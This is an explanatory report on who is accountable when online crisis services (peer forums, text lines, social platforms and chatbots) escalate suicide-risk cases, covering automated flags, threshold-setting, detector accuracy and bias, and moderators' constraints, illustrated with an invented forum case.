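# Who is accountable for escalation in online crisis support: automated flags, moderators, clinicians and managers

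## What online crisis support is and who takes part in an escalation decision

Online crisis support is help that people in suicidal or other acute distress seek through written messages, whether on a forum, by text, on a social network or in a conversation with an AI system. Some services are set up to give this help, while others have a different purpose but find people in crisis among their users. In both cases, someone has to decide whether to escalate a case, which means passing it to a person with more authority, more expertise or the power to act offline.

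An escalation decision usually involves software and several people. The software flags messages that may indicate risk. A moderator, paid or volunteer, reads the flagged message and replies to it, hides it or refers it to a duty clinician, a mental health professional on call who decides referred cases. Managers may never see the message, but they have already set the threshold for flagging and the number of people on shift to read flagged messages. Many services also have a commissioner, which is a health body, university or employer that pays on behalf of the users.

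### Four kinds of service

A moderated peer forum is a discussion site where people with mental health problems support one another while staff watch. *Understanding Safety in Online Mental Health Forums* (Marshall, Caton and colleagues, 2025) studied three British forums, and how closely they were watched varied a good deal. Trained volunteers moderated one, typically in the daytime. On another, for young people, a paid team read every post before it appeared. A National Health Service provider ran the third for its own patients, with health professionals, paid moderators and volunteers, again mostly in the daytime. Forums tend to disclaim crisis work. Togetherall, a commercial peer forum, tells members on its *In Crisis?* page that it cannot manage emergencies face to face or "provide ongoing crisis support". The Australian charity SANE makes the same disclaimer, explaining that most of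 the help on its forums comes from other members and that replies are not instant.

A crisis text line connects a person with a trained counsellor for a live text conversation. At Crisis Text Line, an American charity, an algorithm sorts incoming texters by risk, volunteers hold the conversations, and clinical supervisors oversee them. The charity reports in *A Decade of Impact* (2023) that about 20 percent of its conversations involve some level of suicidal thought and 3 percent involve imminent risk.

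People write about suicide on general social platforms. *Developing and implementing self-harm and suicide content policies*, from the British helpline charity Samaritans, lists what a platform can do with such a post: monitor it, reduce access to it or remove it. These measures do not directly help the person who wrote the post. Charities sometimes set their own limits on how people use their pages on these platforms. According to the *duty of care framework* (2024) of ReachOut, an Australian youth service, its guidelines tell users that its Facebook page is not for crisis support, and staff direct anyone who raises a sensitive topic there to the ReachOut forums or to professional services.

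When someone talks to an AI chatbot, no other person is in the conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate might change substantially. NPR (2026) used OpenAI's data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI does not present ChatGPT as a crisis service. In May 2026 it added an optional feature that can alert a person the user has chosen, but *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the feature does not replace professional care or crisis services.

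Only the text line calls itself a crisis service, but people in crisis use the other services too. Anonymity is one reason. Of the 504 forum users whom Marshall and colleagues surveyed, 59 percent agreed that they felt safe to post because nobody knew who they were. Another reason is opening hours. Togetherall reports, on an event page of the digital mental health network eMHIC, that 55 percent of member activity takes place outside regular hours and that 63 percent of new members use no other mental health support. Some people will confide only in a chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, the subject of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), was 29 when she told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts and hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. A disclaimer can direct such people elsewhere, but they may not go.

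### The range of responses

A service's responses range from sending a written message to having police sent to the person's door. Handover is the transfer of a case to an outside party. Its most forceful form is emergency dispatch, which means sending police or an ambulance.

| Response | Who can make it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | Software, another member, a moderator | Only the post |
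| Private message | Moderator | A messaging function and time to follow up |
| Clinical contact | Duty clinician | Professional training, and a person who answers |
| Handover to a relative, clinic or mobile crisis team | Duty clinician, or a company's review team | Contact details and, usually, consent |
| Emergency dispatch with consent | Clinician, supervisor or, on a small forum, a moderator | Agreement and a location |
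| Emergency dispatch without consent | The same people | A judgment of imminent risk, and enough data for police to find the person |

A moderator can also decide not to step in. *Responding to suicidal content online*, the National Suicide Prevention Alliance's guide for people who run online communities in England and Wales, starts from the rule that every post about suicide should get a response. The moderator can stay out if other members are already giving safe and adequate support. The guide matches the response to the danger. Someone with suicidal thoughts but no immediate risk needs a place to talk and a pointer to further help. Someone with a plan or clear intent needs one-to-one support from a trained professional, and someone who has already acted needs medical attention.

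Chatbots have a shorter escalation process. If OpenAI's software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may alert their Trusted Contact. A small team of staff then reviews the flagged conversation, aiming to finish within an hour, and decides whether to send the alert. The alert gives the general reason but includes no transcript. No clinician speaks to the user during this process.

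The last two rows of the table differ in whether the person consents, and services disagree about what to do without consent. The 988 Lifeline, the American national network of crisis centres, answers calls, chats and texts. Under its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), a counsellor must first try the least invasive intervention that can keep the person safe. If that fails and the person at imminent risk will not or cannot act for their own safety, the counsellor must request dispatch with or without consent. Under the British guide, a moderator may break confidentiality in listed situations, but does not have to contact the emergency services even then.

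Much of the escalation decision depends on what counts as "imminent risk", which has no common definition. The supplemental guide to 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) defines it as a belief among staff that there is a very short time between the person's present state and actions that could lead to suicide. Crisis Text Line looks for suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to means and an imminent timeframe. It reports that counsellors de-escalated 69 percent of the conversations that met this test. Those conversations were 3 percent of the total, so the remaining 31 percent of them come to about 0.9 percent of all conversations. This fits the charity's statement that fewer than one in a hundred ends with a call to emergency services.

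### One message, from posting to outcome

In this invented case, a university pays a company to run a peer forum for students. At 11.10 on a Tuesday night, a student who posts as Rowan writes that she is worn out, that her friends would be better off without her and that after Friday nobody will need to worry.

Other members see the post first. After months of conversation, they know Rowan better in some ways than the staff do, and they can reply or press a report button. Two of them reply kindly, but neither reports the post.

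By then, the software has scored the text above the threshold. It has only the words of the post to work from and no direct information about how Rowan is. The software can put the post in the moderator's queue and show Rowan a helpline number, and it does both.

The moderator opens the post at 11.55. He is alone on the shift, and other flags came before this one. He can read everything Rowan has written on the forum, and he learns that she stopped seeing a counsellor last month. He hides the post because it names a day, which could distress or endanger other readers. He writes to her privately to explain why and asks whether she is thinking about suicide. When she has not answered by 12.20, he refers the case to the duty clinician.

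She reads it at 12.30. She has the post, the history, the moderator's note and the account record, which holds an email address, an IP address and the name of the university. She doesn't have Rowan's surname or street address, and she can't hear Rowan's voice. She sees apparent intent and a date, but no sign that Rowan has already acted. She judges the risk serious but not imminent and decides not to call the police yet. She sends Rowan a message offering to talk by phone and plans to reconsider by 1.15. A colleague using a different definition of "imminent" might well have called the police.

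Rowan answers at 1.05. They talk, make a plan for the night and agree that the clinician will hand the case to the university's counselling service in the morning. The service takes over at nine, and the forum receives no further information about the case.

If Rowan had stayed silent, the clinician would have had to decide again whether to contact the police, with the same limited information on record. At ReachOut, which uses a similar procedure, the decision to contact emergency services depends partly on how much identifying information staff can gather. Police decide whether to act on a report, and they may be unable to if they have very little information. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance warns moderators that they will usually not find out what happened.

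It is hard to identify a single moment when someone decided to escalate Rowan's case. Two members decided not to report her. The moderator decided to hide the post, write to Rowan, wait, and then refer the case. The clinician made the most serious decision of the night, which was not to involve the police, and there would be no record of it unless she wrote it down. Managers had made their decisions months before. Their rules can allow long delays. ReachOut's procedures, for example, set a maximum of 24 hours for escalating high-risk comments, with quicker responses in business hours. Under a similar limit, Rowan's post could have waited until the following night without anyone breaking a rule.

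### Causing, having a task, being accountable and being liable

People who ask who was "responsible" for the outcome may mean any of four things. One is who or what caused it, in the sense of making a difference to it. The software's flag helped cause the phone call, since without it the moderator might never have opened the post. A cause doesn't have to be a person or involve any wrongdoing.

A task is work that comes with a role. The moderator's task was to read the queue and refer any case he could not settle to the clinician. He had completed it once she had the case, whatever she did next.

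Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The manager who put one moderator on the night shift is accountable to the university for the 45 minutes that Rowan's post sat unread, because the university can demand an explanation and take its contract elsewhere. She was probably asleep at the time, but the moderator on duty had no say in staffing.

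Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or accept a penalty for it. If Rowan had come to harm, and a court had found that the company breached a duty of care to her, the company would be liable to pay damages. Whether such a duty exists depends on the country and the kind of service.

The definition of accountability used here is stricter than the ordinary one. Togetherall's *Built on a foundation of clinical rigor and integrity* describes the company as "held accountable" by a Guardian Council of outside mental health experts. That meets the definition only if the council can act when an answer doesn't satisfy it. The 988 Lifeline comes closer. Its centres must hold a supervisory review of every emergency dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, and its supplemental guide ties the review to "the accountability that is essential when an individual's right to choose is taken away".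 The review brings together the staff who took part and a supervisor, who can call for more training, but the person who got the unwanted visit has no stated place in it. The 988 Lifeline policy also doesn't require a matching review when a counsellor decides against dispatch, so a clinician who decided as Rowan's did would not have to explain the decision to anyone under that rule.

### The missed person and the unwanted intervention

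A service can fail to reach someone at real risk, or force help on someone who does not want it. In the first case, the person may die or be badly injured when help was available. Sometimes the service has no way to bring in help. Trusted Contact did not exist when Rottenberg, who later died by suicide, was confiding in ChatGPT. It now exists, but only for people who set it up in advance, and nothing in the sign-up mentioned it when NPR had a new user open an account. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. That belief gives them a reason not to nominate anyone.

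Unwanted intervention does a different kind of harm. Spencer-Thomas (2021) explains that in most parts of the United States a rescue without consent means a 911 call and police at the door, which can be traumatic if the officers lack training and raises the risk of arrest and violence for people of colour and many LGBTQ+ people. Crisis Text Line acknowledges that police involvement can be a risk. These interventions are rare. Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers the 988 Lifeline, reports in its *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) that under 2 percent of calls involve contact with emergency services. CBS News reports from Vibrant's data that about 1 percent of callers get an involuntary rescue.

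The main disagreement is over whether to intervene against a person's wishes even when the judgment of risk is correct. The 988 Lifeline accepts coercion as a last resort for a person who would otherwise probably die. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), which draws mainly on the accounts of people who sought help, calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions. Better detection would reduce mistaken police visits but would not settle this disagreement.

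Each of the two errors also makes the other more likely. In a Pew survey that CBS News cites, around one in five adults worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement or a forced hospital stay. Someone with that fear has a reason to keep quiet or to go where nobody will call the police, which makes them easier to miss.

Any service that looks for risk has to balance missed cases against false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Similarly, a system that catches a useful share of dangerous conversations has to tolerate some false alarms. A false alarm does not immediately lead to an unwanted intervention. It first takes a few minutes of a moderator's time, and it does serious harm only if the people who handle the case afterwards repeat the mistake.

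## The automated flag: what it measures and who sets the threshold

Rowan's post reached a moderator because software gave it a score above a threshold. Services use several kinds of detector to produce these scores, and each kind makes different mistakes.

### From a message to a score

The simplest detector is a keyword list. When Crisis Text Line opened in 2013, its staff drew up, mostly on instinct, a list of 50 words they expected from texters at high risk, and a program searched each texter's first messages for them. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that the list flagged texters who wrote that they were depressed but not suicidal, because the word "suicidal" was there, and missed texters who described what they were about to do in words outside the list. However, anyone can check why a keyword list flagged a message.

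A trained classifier learns which words and phrases go with each label from messages that people have already labelled. It then gives each new message a score, usually between 0 and 1. Crisis Text Line replaced its list with a classifier that learned from the risk ratings counsellors entered after each conversation. In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, false alarms fell by 52 percent and the miss rate by 13 percent. The charity also reported an accuracy of 90.2 percent, but accuracy is less informative when imminent risk is rare. At the charity's more recent rate of 3 percent imminent risk, a program that never flagged anyone would be 97 percent accurate.

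Some services combine the two. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe a system at Cerebral, an American telehealth company whose patients can message their clinicians. A filter of 275 words and phrases discards messages that contain none of them, and a classifier scores the rest. Patients sent 102,471 messages in October 2022, and the filter removed nine in ten. Only about 0.55 percent of all the messages were real crises, a category that included domestic violence and threats to others.

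A moderation API is a ready-made classifier run by another company. The crisis service sends it a message and gets back scores for categories such as violence or self-harm. OpenAI's version returns a continuous score for self-harm and another for intent, while Microsoft's Azure tool grades self-harm from 0 to 7. Vendors build these tools to find content that breaks a platform's rules, and they differ in what they flag. *FigSIM* (2026) compared three of them on the same set of memes about suicide. All three flagged more of the severe memes than the mild ones, but Azure's tool flagged the most overall. A service that changes vendor may therefore unintentionally change who gets flagged.

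In the newest approach, the service gives a general language model a written description of each risk level and asks it to pick one. This needs no training data, and the service can change the detector by rewriting a paragraph. Whoever writes the instructions is therefore setting a threshold in words. For example, telling the model to choose the higher level when in doubt lowers the threshold.

### What a flag can set off

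At Crisis Text Line, a flag moves the texter to the top of the queue. The charity's *Detecting Crisis*, written after December 2017, reports that its newer neural networks identified 86 percent of people at severe imminent risk from their opening messages alone. The charity said it could now serve 94 percent of high-risk texters in under five minutes, and Swaminathan and colleagues report that the median wait for these texters fell from eight minutes to three. These figures are old and come from the charity itself, but they show how much reordering the queue can shorten waits for high-risk texters.

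Mistakes matter less when a flag only reorders the queue, because a texter whom the software misses still reaches a counsellor, just later, as long as the service can answer everyone. When it can't, a low rank can mean no reply. In 2020 the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the forerunner of 988, responded to only about 30 percent of chats and 56 percent of texts, according to Swaminathan and colleagues.

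A flag can also alert a person. Cerebral's program ran every ten minutes and posted likely crisis messages to a staff chat channel, where a crisis specialist marked whether each one was flagged correctly. The median time from a patient's message to a specialist's decision was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Before the system, responses had taken more than nine hours on average.

Another option is to send a standard message, such as a helpline number. A false alarm then does little more than irritate the user, so a service can set a low threshold for sending the message. In a chatbot, the conversational model may also offer the number on its own. *Beyond Simulations* examined 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot that also has a separate safety classifier. Clinicians confirmed 80 sessions in which the classifier had missed suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the chatbot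 had given crisis resources in 77 of them. This result is reassuring about the helpline number, but less so for any service that relies on the classifier to bring in a person.

Finally, a flag can cause software to hold back a forum post or end a chatbot conversation. A false alarm does more damage here because it cuts off someone who may have been asking for help. A service that uses one score for all these purposes has reason to set a different threshold for each.

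### What the score measures

A high score means that a message resembles others that people labelled as risky, not that the writer will attempt suicide. The systematic review *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* warns against treating the two as the same, particularly when the labels come from single posts rather than an independent assessment of the person.

Predicting what people will do is much harder. A press release on Scimex (2025) described a review of machine learning algorithms built for that purpose. The algorithms had rated as low risk more than half of the people who later sought care for self-harm or died by suicide. Six percent of the people they rated as high risk died by suicide. The reviewers concluded that the algorithms did no better than traditional risk questionnaires.

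Human labels can be wrong, which complicates even the modest task of matching them. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* tested a classifier on text conversations from SafeUT, a crisis counselling service. The classifier wrongly flagged 7.11 percent of lower-risk encounters and missed 37.98 percent of higher-risk ones. When the researchers read the misclassified conversations, they found signs of higher risk in many of the supposed false alarms and lower levels of risk in many of the misses, so some of the classifier's errors may have been errors in the labels.

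### Detecting risk and grading it

A duty clinician needs to know how serious a case is, and a flag may not help much with that. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested how well current tools grade severity. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and Kim, a psychiatrist, placed each on a four-level scale based on a standard clinical instrument:

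- **Indicator** (127 posts): the post mentions suicide but gives no sign that the writer is at risk, as when someone is worried about a friend.
- **Ideation** (54 posts): the writer is hopeless or wishes not to exist, but has no plan.
- **Behavior** (123 posts): the writer is actively thinking about suicide, with signs such as urgency or access to means.
- **Attempt** (212 posts): the writer describes a past or imminent attempt, or says goodbye.

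The levels correspond to different responses. The first calls only for making resources available, while the last is a psychiatric emergency.

The study's main measure, F1, combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall (also called sensitivity), the share of true cases that the tool finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low. "High-risk F1" is the F1 for the top two levels treated as one category. "Macro F1" is the plain average of the F1 scores for each of the four levels, so a tool can't score well by ignoring a level with few cases.

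| Tool | High-risk F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.860 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, clinical prompt | 0.855 | 0.498 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinical prompt | 0.836 | 0.562 |
| Claude Fable 5, clinical prompt | 0.773 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o, clinical prompt | 0.724 | 0.509 |
| Random guessing | 0.565 | 0.238 |

OpenAI's endpoint was the best tool for separating serious posts from less serious ones, but it was poor at telling the four levels apart. It tended to rate posts too high, putting 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the top level. A clinician could not tell from the flag alone whether a person had a vague wish not to exist or was in immediate danger. Claude Haiku 4.5, given a prompt in which Kim had defined each level, graded the posts better than the endpoint, and its errors were mostly one level out. The 95 percent intervals for macro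 F1 are 0.354 to 0.439 for the endpoint and 0.519 to 0.599 for the prompted model, so the difference is too large to be sampling noise.

Almost two thirds of the posts were in the top two levels, so a tool that called every post high-risk would have scored about 0.787, against the endpoint's 0.860. GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 both scored below 0.787, even though they graded the four levels better than the endpoint did. A service that only wants a rough first split between high-risk posts and the rest has little reason to switch from the endpoint.

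Krishnan and colleagues tried several ways to improve the language models' grading. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason step by step lowered its macro F1 to 0.435, and combining several models by vote did not beat the best single model. The gap between the endpoint and Claude Haiku 4.5 widened on a second set of 405 short sentences written by a clinician, some of which had nothing to do with suicide. The endpoint's high-risk F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, against 0.879 for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the endpoint rated too many of the milder sentences as serious.

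The main weakness of the study is that one psychiatrist wrote the scale, labelled all the posts and wrote the prompt. He wrote the prompt before he labelled anything, and two colleagues who relabelled 20 posts never differed from him by more than one level. Still, a prompt and labels from the same person are likely to agree. The comparison also changes both the type of system and the instructions, so it can't show that the clinical wording made the difference. The endpoint doesn't produce four levels, so the researchers created them by choosing cut-offs by eye, and better cut-offs might have improved its results.

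The posts came from one English-language forum where nearly everyone is writing about suicide. The researchers also chose them purposively, so once they had enough posts of one severity, they looked for posts of another. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a tool would raise among ordinary messages, which depends on how rare risk is and where the service sets its threshold.

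### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

There is a standard way to choose a threshold. Suppose that the probability that a message comes from someone at risk is p. If the service flags the message, it pays the cost of a false alarm, C_fp, whenever the person is not at risk, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it does not flag the message, it pays the cost of a miss, C_fn, whenever the person is at risk, and the expected cost is p × C_fn. Flagging is the better choice when

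p × C_fn ≥ (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent, and the service should flag messages even when the writer is very probably safe.

The formula assumes that the score is a true probability, so that about two of every 100 messages scored at 0.02 come from people at risk. Many scores are not true probabilities. The formula also treats all false alarms as equally harmful, but the hundredth of the night is worse than the first because it delays everyone behind it.

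Cerebral used this method. Six people, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, said how many false alarms they would be willing to review to avoid one missed crisis, and after a discussion they settled on 20. That implies a threshold of 0.048, but the system ran at 0.01, which would imply a ratio of 99 to 1 if the scores were true probabilities. They probably weren't, because almost a third of the messages used to train the model were crises, far more than in normal traffic. We can therefore learn little from the threshold about what the six people valued, and holding them to account would require the record of their discussion. They were also asked only about the time staff spend on false alarms, not about what a false alarm might do to the patient.

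A hypothetical example shows how much the threshold affects who is flagged. A service receives 10,000 messages, each from a different person, and 100 of those people are at risk. Its software can use a looser or a stricter threshold. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk people it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else it does not flag.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
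| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| People at risk flagged | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Total flags | 585 | 169 |
| People at risk missed | 10 | 30 |
| Review time at ten minutes a flag | 97.5 hours | about 28 hours |

The looser threshold finds 20 more people and raises 396 more false alarms, so it is worth choosing if a miss is at least 19.8 times as bad as a false alarm. At a ratio of 50 to 1, the looser threshold is clearly better. At 10 to 1 the stricter one is better, and at Cerebral's 20 to 1 they are almost equal. Two conscientious managers with the same software could therefore choose different thresholds if they disagree about how much worse a miss is.

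Either threshold can fail if there are too few moderators. Suppose the service picks the looser threshold but has only 30 hours of moderators' time, enough to read 180 flags. If the moderators read flags in order of arrival, they will reach about 28 of the people at risk. At the stricter threshold, they would have time to read every flag and would reach 70. In this case, a manager who loosened the threshold out of caution, without adding staff, would make the service worse.

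### Deciding who goes unread

Whoever sets the threshold decides which messages no human will read. In the example, a manager who chooses the stricter setting accepts that no one will read the messages of 30 people at risk, rather than 10, and she won't know who they are. Moderators can't answer for messages that never reached their queue, so any explanation of why those people got no reply has to come from the person who set the threshold.

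This is less true where staff read everything. Cerebral's staff still went through unflagged messages as part of their normal work, and the paid team on the young people's forum in Marshall and colleagues' study read every post before it appeared. In such services a flag affects how soon someone reads a message, and the threshold matters less.

It is often unclear who chose the threshold. It might have been a data scientist who wanted good results on a test set. Soldaini, Walsh and colleagues (2018), in *Helping or Hurting?*, needed to sort 64,079 posts from the ReachOut forums for research, and they picked a cut-off of 0.7751 because it missed none of the posts in their test set that needed attention. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that the cut-off will catch every such post in new data. The threshold might also be a vendor's default that nobody at the service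 has questioned. A vendor can also update the model behind its API, which shifts the scores while the service's threshold stays the same.

The people a service misses are also hard to count. A moderator sees each false alarm and can mark it as one, but a miss is discovered only if somebody finds it another way. At Cerebral, a miss was recorded only when staff came across the message and entered it in a spreadsheet. Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.5 percent on this basis, but their figures conflict. Their review of errors mentions 4 crisis messages that the word filter screened out, while their table of messages lists 28. If the larger number is right, the whole system caught about 93 percent of crisis messages. In the Ash study, clinicians checked only sessions that another AI model had picked out, so the 80 misses are a minimum.

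### Unequal errors

A threshold that works for one group of users may work badly for another. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, trained models on transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline, both in the original Arabic and in an English machine translation. The test set was tiny. The best Arabic model found 12 of its 18 high-risk calls (66.7 percent), and the best English model found 16 (88.9 percent). The two models were nearly equal at ranking calls by risk, so much of the gap may come from their thresholds, which the researchers had not adjusted. A service could set a separate threshold for each language if somebody checked how well the model worked in each. Checking matters most when a service uses a model without further training. Before it was trained on the helpline's calls, the Arabic model found none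 of the high-risk ones.

Translating posts into English is not a dependable solution. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven models on posts about depression and suicide in six languages. When they translated the posts into English and back again, GPT-4o's best F1 on suicidal thoughts dropped by 0.07 in each of the four languages with such data. The choice of model made a bigger difference. Without examples to learn from, GPT-4o scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on those posts, and Ministral 8B, a small open model, scored between 0.23 and 0.56. The datasets differ too much to rank the languages, and newer models may do better. But a service that picks a small model to save money should test it in every language its users write. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, also found that GPT-4o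 and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English.

The evidence on dialect comes from tasks other than detecting self-harm. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research in which classifiers labelled African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were about 4 percent less accurate on African American Language. A detector that misclassifies a dialect when screening for insults seems likely to misclassify it when screening for despair, but this needs testing.

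Studies differ on which demographic groups get less accurate results. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) tested language models on psychiatric decisions and found that their triage answers were 8 percent more accurate for patients described as men than for patients described as women. *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* used medical records instead of written cases and found that detection from diagnosis codes was weaker for boys than for girls, and weakest for Hispanic boys under 13. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports lower sensitivity for Black and Hispanic patients, but one of its tests included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide. At Cerebral, the system did as well for patients aged 18 to 21 as for everyone else, on about 40 crisis messages. The researchers published no comparison by sex or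 ethnicity.

A service can run its own check for demographic bias. *HALF* (2025) describes a method in which a language model removes clues to the writer's identity from a post, and the tester then adds 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age in turn. If the score changes, the added description must be the reason. This will not catch problems with dialect, because the wording of the post stays the same.

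Any test of the flag has to count misses as well as false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, ran five open moderation systems on hate speech in eleven languages. They found that the language a system handles worst can appear the most fairly treated if only false alarms are reported. A manager who relies on moderators' complaints about false alarms could likewise conclude that the flag works best for the users it misses most often.

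## The moderator: acting on a flag, or without one

A flag can trigger an automatic message, but otherwise it does nothing for the person who wrote the post until a moderator opens it. What happens then depends on what the moderator can find out, what the service allows them to do and how many moderators are on shift.

### From opening a flag to closing it

The moderator reads the flagged post, then the rest of the thread and the writer's earlier posts, because some posts mean little without this context. Perry and Christensen (2024), in *Keeping users experiencing a suicidal crisis safe online*, describe a thread that began with a single line asking what the point was. An experienced forum member took it as a sign of danger, replied with encouragement and called a moderator.

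Next, the moderator judges how serious the post is. Services write criteria for this, but moderators also rely on experience. For *Moderating Mental Health*, McCosker (2022) interviewed seven moderators and managers at three Australian non-profit forums, all of which used software to rank posts by urgency. One participant said the team answered flagged posts from training and intuition, with a quick reference guide to hand. At another forum, moderators became more tolerant during the Covid pandemic and let frustrated members vent. The same flag could therefore get a different response at another forum or in another year.

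When moderators can't tell how serious a post is, they have to ask the person who wrote it. On the forum that Perry and Christensen studied, moderators usually posted a short public note saying that an email was on its way. The email asked whether the person had someone to talk to and whether they were worried about their immediate safety. It also listed crisis services and asked the person to confirm that they were safe. The public note also let everyone else in the thread know that a member of staff had taken over.

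The moderator may also edit or hide the post to protect other readers, but this can hurt the person who wrote it. For *I Want to Be Stepping in More*, Perry, Lamont-Mills and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 professional moderators, some of whom found editing the hardest part of the job. People who have just found the courage to describe their distress may take an edit as a rejection. One moderator had received an email from a disheartened user who said he would not come back.

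If a moderator can't handle a case, the next step is to refer it. The Mix, a British online support service for people under 25, has a supervisor on shift during its live group chats. For *Barriers and Facilitators to User Engagement and Moderation for Web-Based Peer Support* (2025), Ananya, Tuuli and colleagues interviewed eight of the service's 52 moderators, who valued being able to ask the supervisor what to do. The moderators also had a handbook with questions to ask someone in crisis. At the three organisations in the study by Perry and colleagues, moderators mostly referred people at risk to outside crisis services.

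Finally, the moderator can dismiss the flag or wait to see whether other members help. Robinson, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums*, warn that a moderator who replies too soon can stop members from connecting, but they advise a timely response to anyone who is new or whose post suggests risk. They also recommend a function that marks posts for continued monitoring, because a moderator who waits has to remember to come back to the post, possibly after a change of shift.

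In a live chat, the moderator has to do all this in seconds. A user of The Mix described five or ten conversations going on at once, and a moderator there admitted that a message may get missed. Missing a message in a chat differs from replying slowly on a forum, because the chat moves on and perhaps nobody will scroll back to the message.

### What the moderator usually cannot see

Most peer forums let people post anonymously, so a moderator often has no name or address for the person. The moderators Perry and colleagues interviewed repeatedly mentioned how little they knew. They could ask whether someone was safe, but they couldn't tell whether the answer was honest. They couldn't hear or see the person, and a post was harder to read if the writer was very distressed or seemed not to have English as a first language.

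They often didn't learn what happened afterwards either. Their shift ended in the middle of a crisis, the emergency services did not report back, or the user never returned to the forum. One moderator assumed that, statistically, some users must have died by suicide, but she had no way of knowing.

A moderator who rarely learns the outcome can't find out which of their judgments were wrong. This also limits what they can be held accountable for. The moderator can explain a decision by what was on the screen at the time, and a supervisor can check whether it followed the rules, but neither usually knows whether it helped.

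Anonymity is also one reason people in crisis use these forums. A moderator at The Mix reported that some members held back because they feared staff would break confidentiality and call the police. A service that collects addresses so it can act on the most serious posts may therefore receive fewer such posts.

Some services know who their users are. At Cerebral, the telehealth company discussed in the previous section, each crisis alert links to the patient's medical record. The crisis specialist who opens the alert can see who sent the message and what treatment they are having. A forum moderator would not have this information, even with an equally accurate flag.

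### Clinical skills that the job leaves unused

Many moderators have the training to do more than their service permits. Between October 2019 and February 2020, Perry and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators from three organisations, who worked in the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. All had a degree-level qualification in a field such as counselling, psychology, social work or communications, and ten were registered with a professional body. The forums advertised that qualified staff were present, but they were not crisis services and limited moderators to identifying risk and directing people elsewhere. A team leader said that new moderators had to be trained to "scale back a lot of their skills".

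One moderator, Maria (a pseudonym), had been supporting a user who had a plan and intended to act on it, though not immediately. The user had spent hours on the phone with a crisis team that day and felt let down. The best suggestion Maria could make was that the user contact the same team again.

Perry and colleagues argue that organisations should let qualified moderators use more of their skills, but accept that this would raise practical problems. For instance, a clinician's licence often covers only one state or country, and a moderator may not know where an anonymous user lives. Their sample was small and made up of volunteers, so we can't tell from it how many moderators feel this way. But the study does show that a service can employ someone able to assess a crisis and instruct them not to treat it. If a user then gets only a list of phone numbers, whoever wrote the moderator's job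 description should have to explain why.

Two years later, Perry and Christensen came to a different conclusion. They used conversation analysis, which examines how each message responds to the ones before it, to study 34 threads from one large forum. The threads contained 617 posts by 86 users and 16 moderators, and the researchers also read 56 related emails. They found that other members offered most of the sympathy, while moderators concentrated on the danger and steered the conversation towards what the person could do to stay safe. The researchers considered the moderators' work skilled, and believed that it kept people safe at the moment of greatest risk and that moderators did not need to do more.

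The evidence for that last claim is weak. "Safe" here means the conversation had turned to safety, and the study did not follow anyone up. In one thread, a user answered a moderator's list of helplines by saying they were already in an emergency department. The researchers treat this as a response to the moderator's advice, but the user may have gone there before reading it. In another, a user who had described a plan wrote after the moderator's email that they now felt low rather than suicidal. In the same message, the user mentioned an appointment on Thursday and worried about not making it that far. The researchers count this exchange as a success, and the moderator took no further part in it.

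The researchers found the threads by searching for moderators' emails about suicide and working back to the discussions, so a post that no moderator noticed was unlikely to enter the sample. The study describes well what moderators do once they have spotted someone, and the interviews are better evidence of what they would like to do, but neither can show whether a wider role would save lives.

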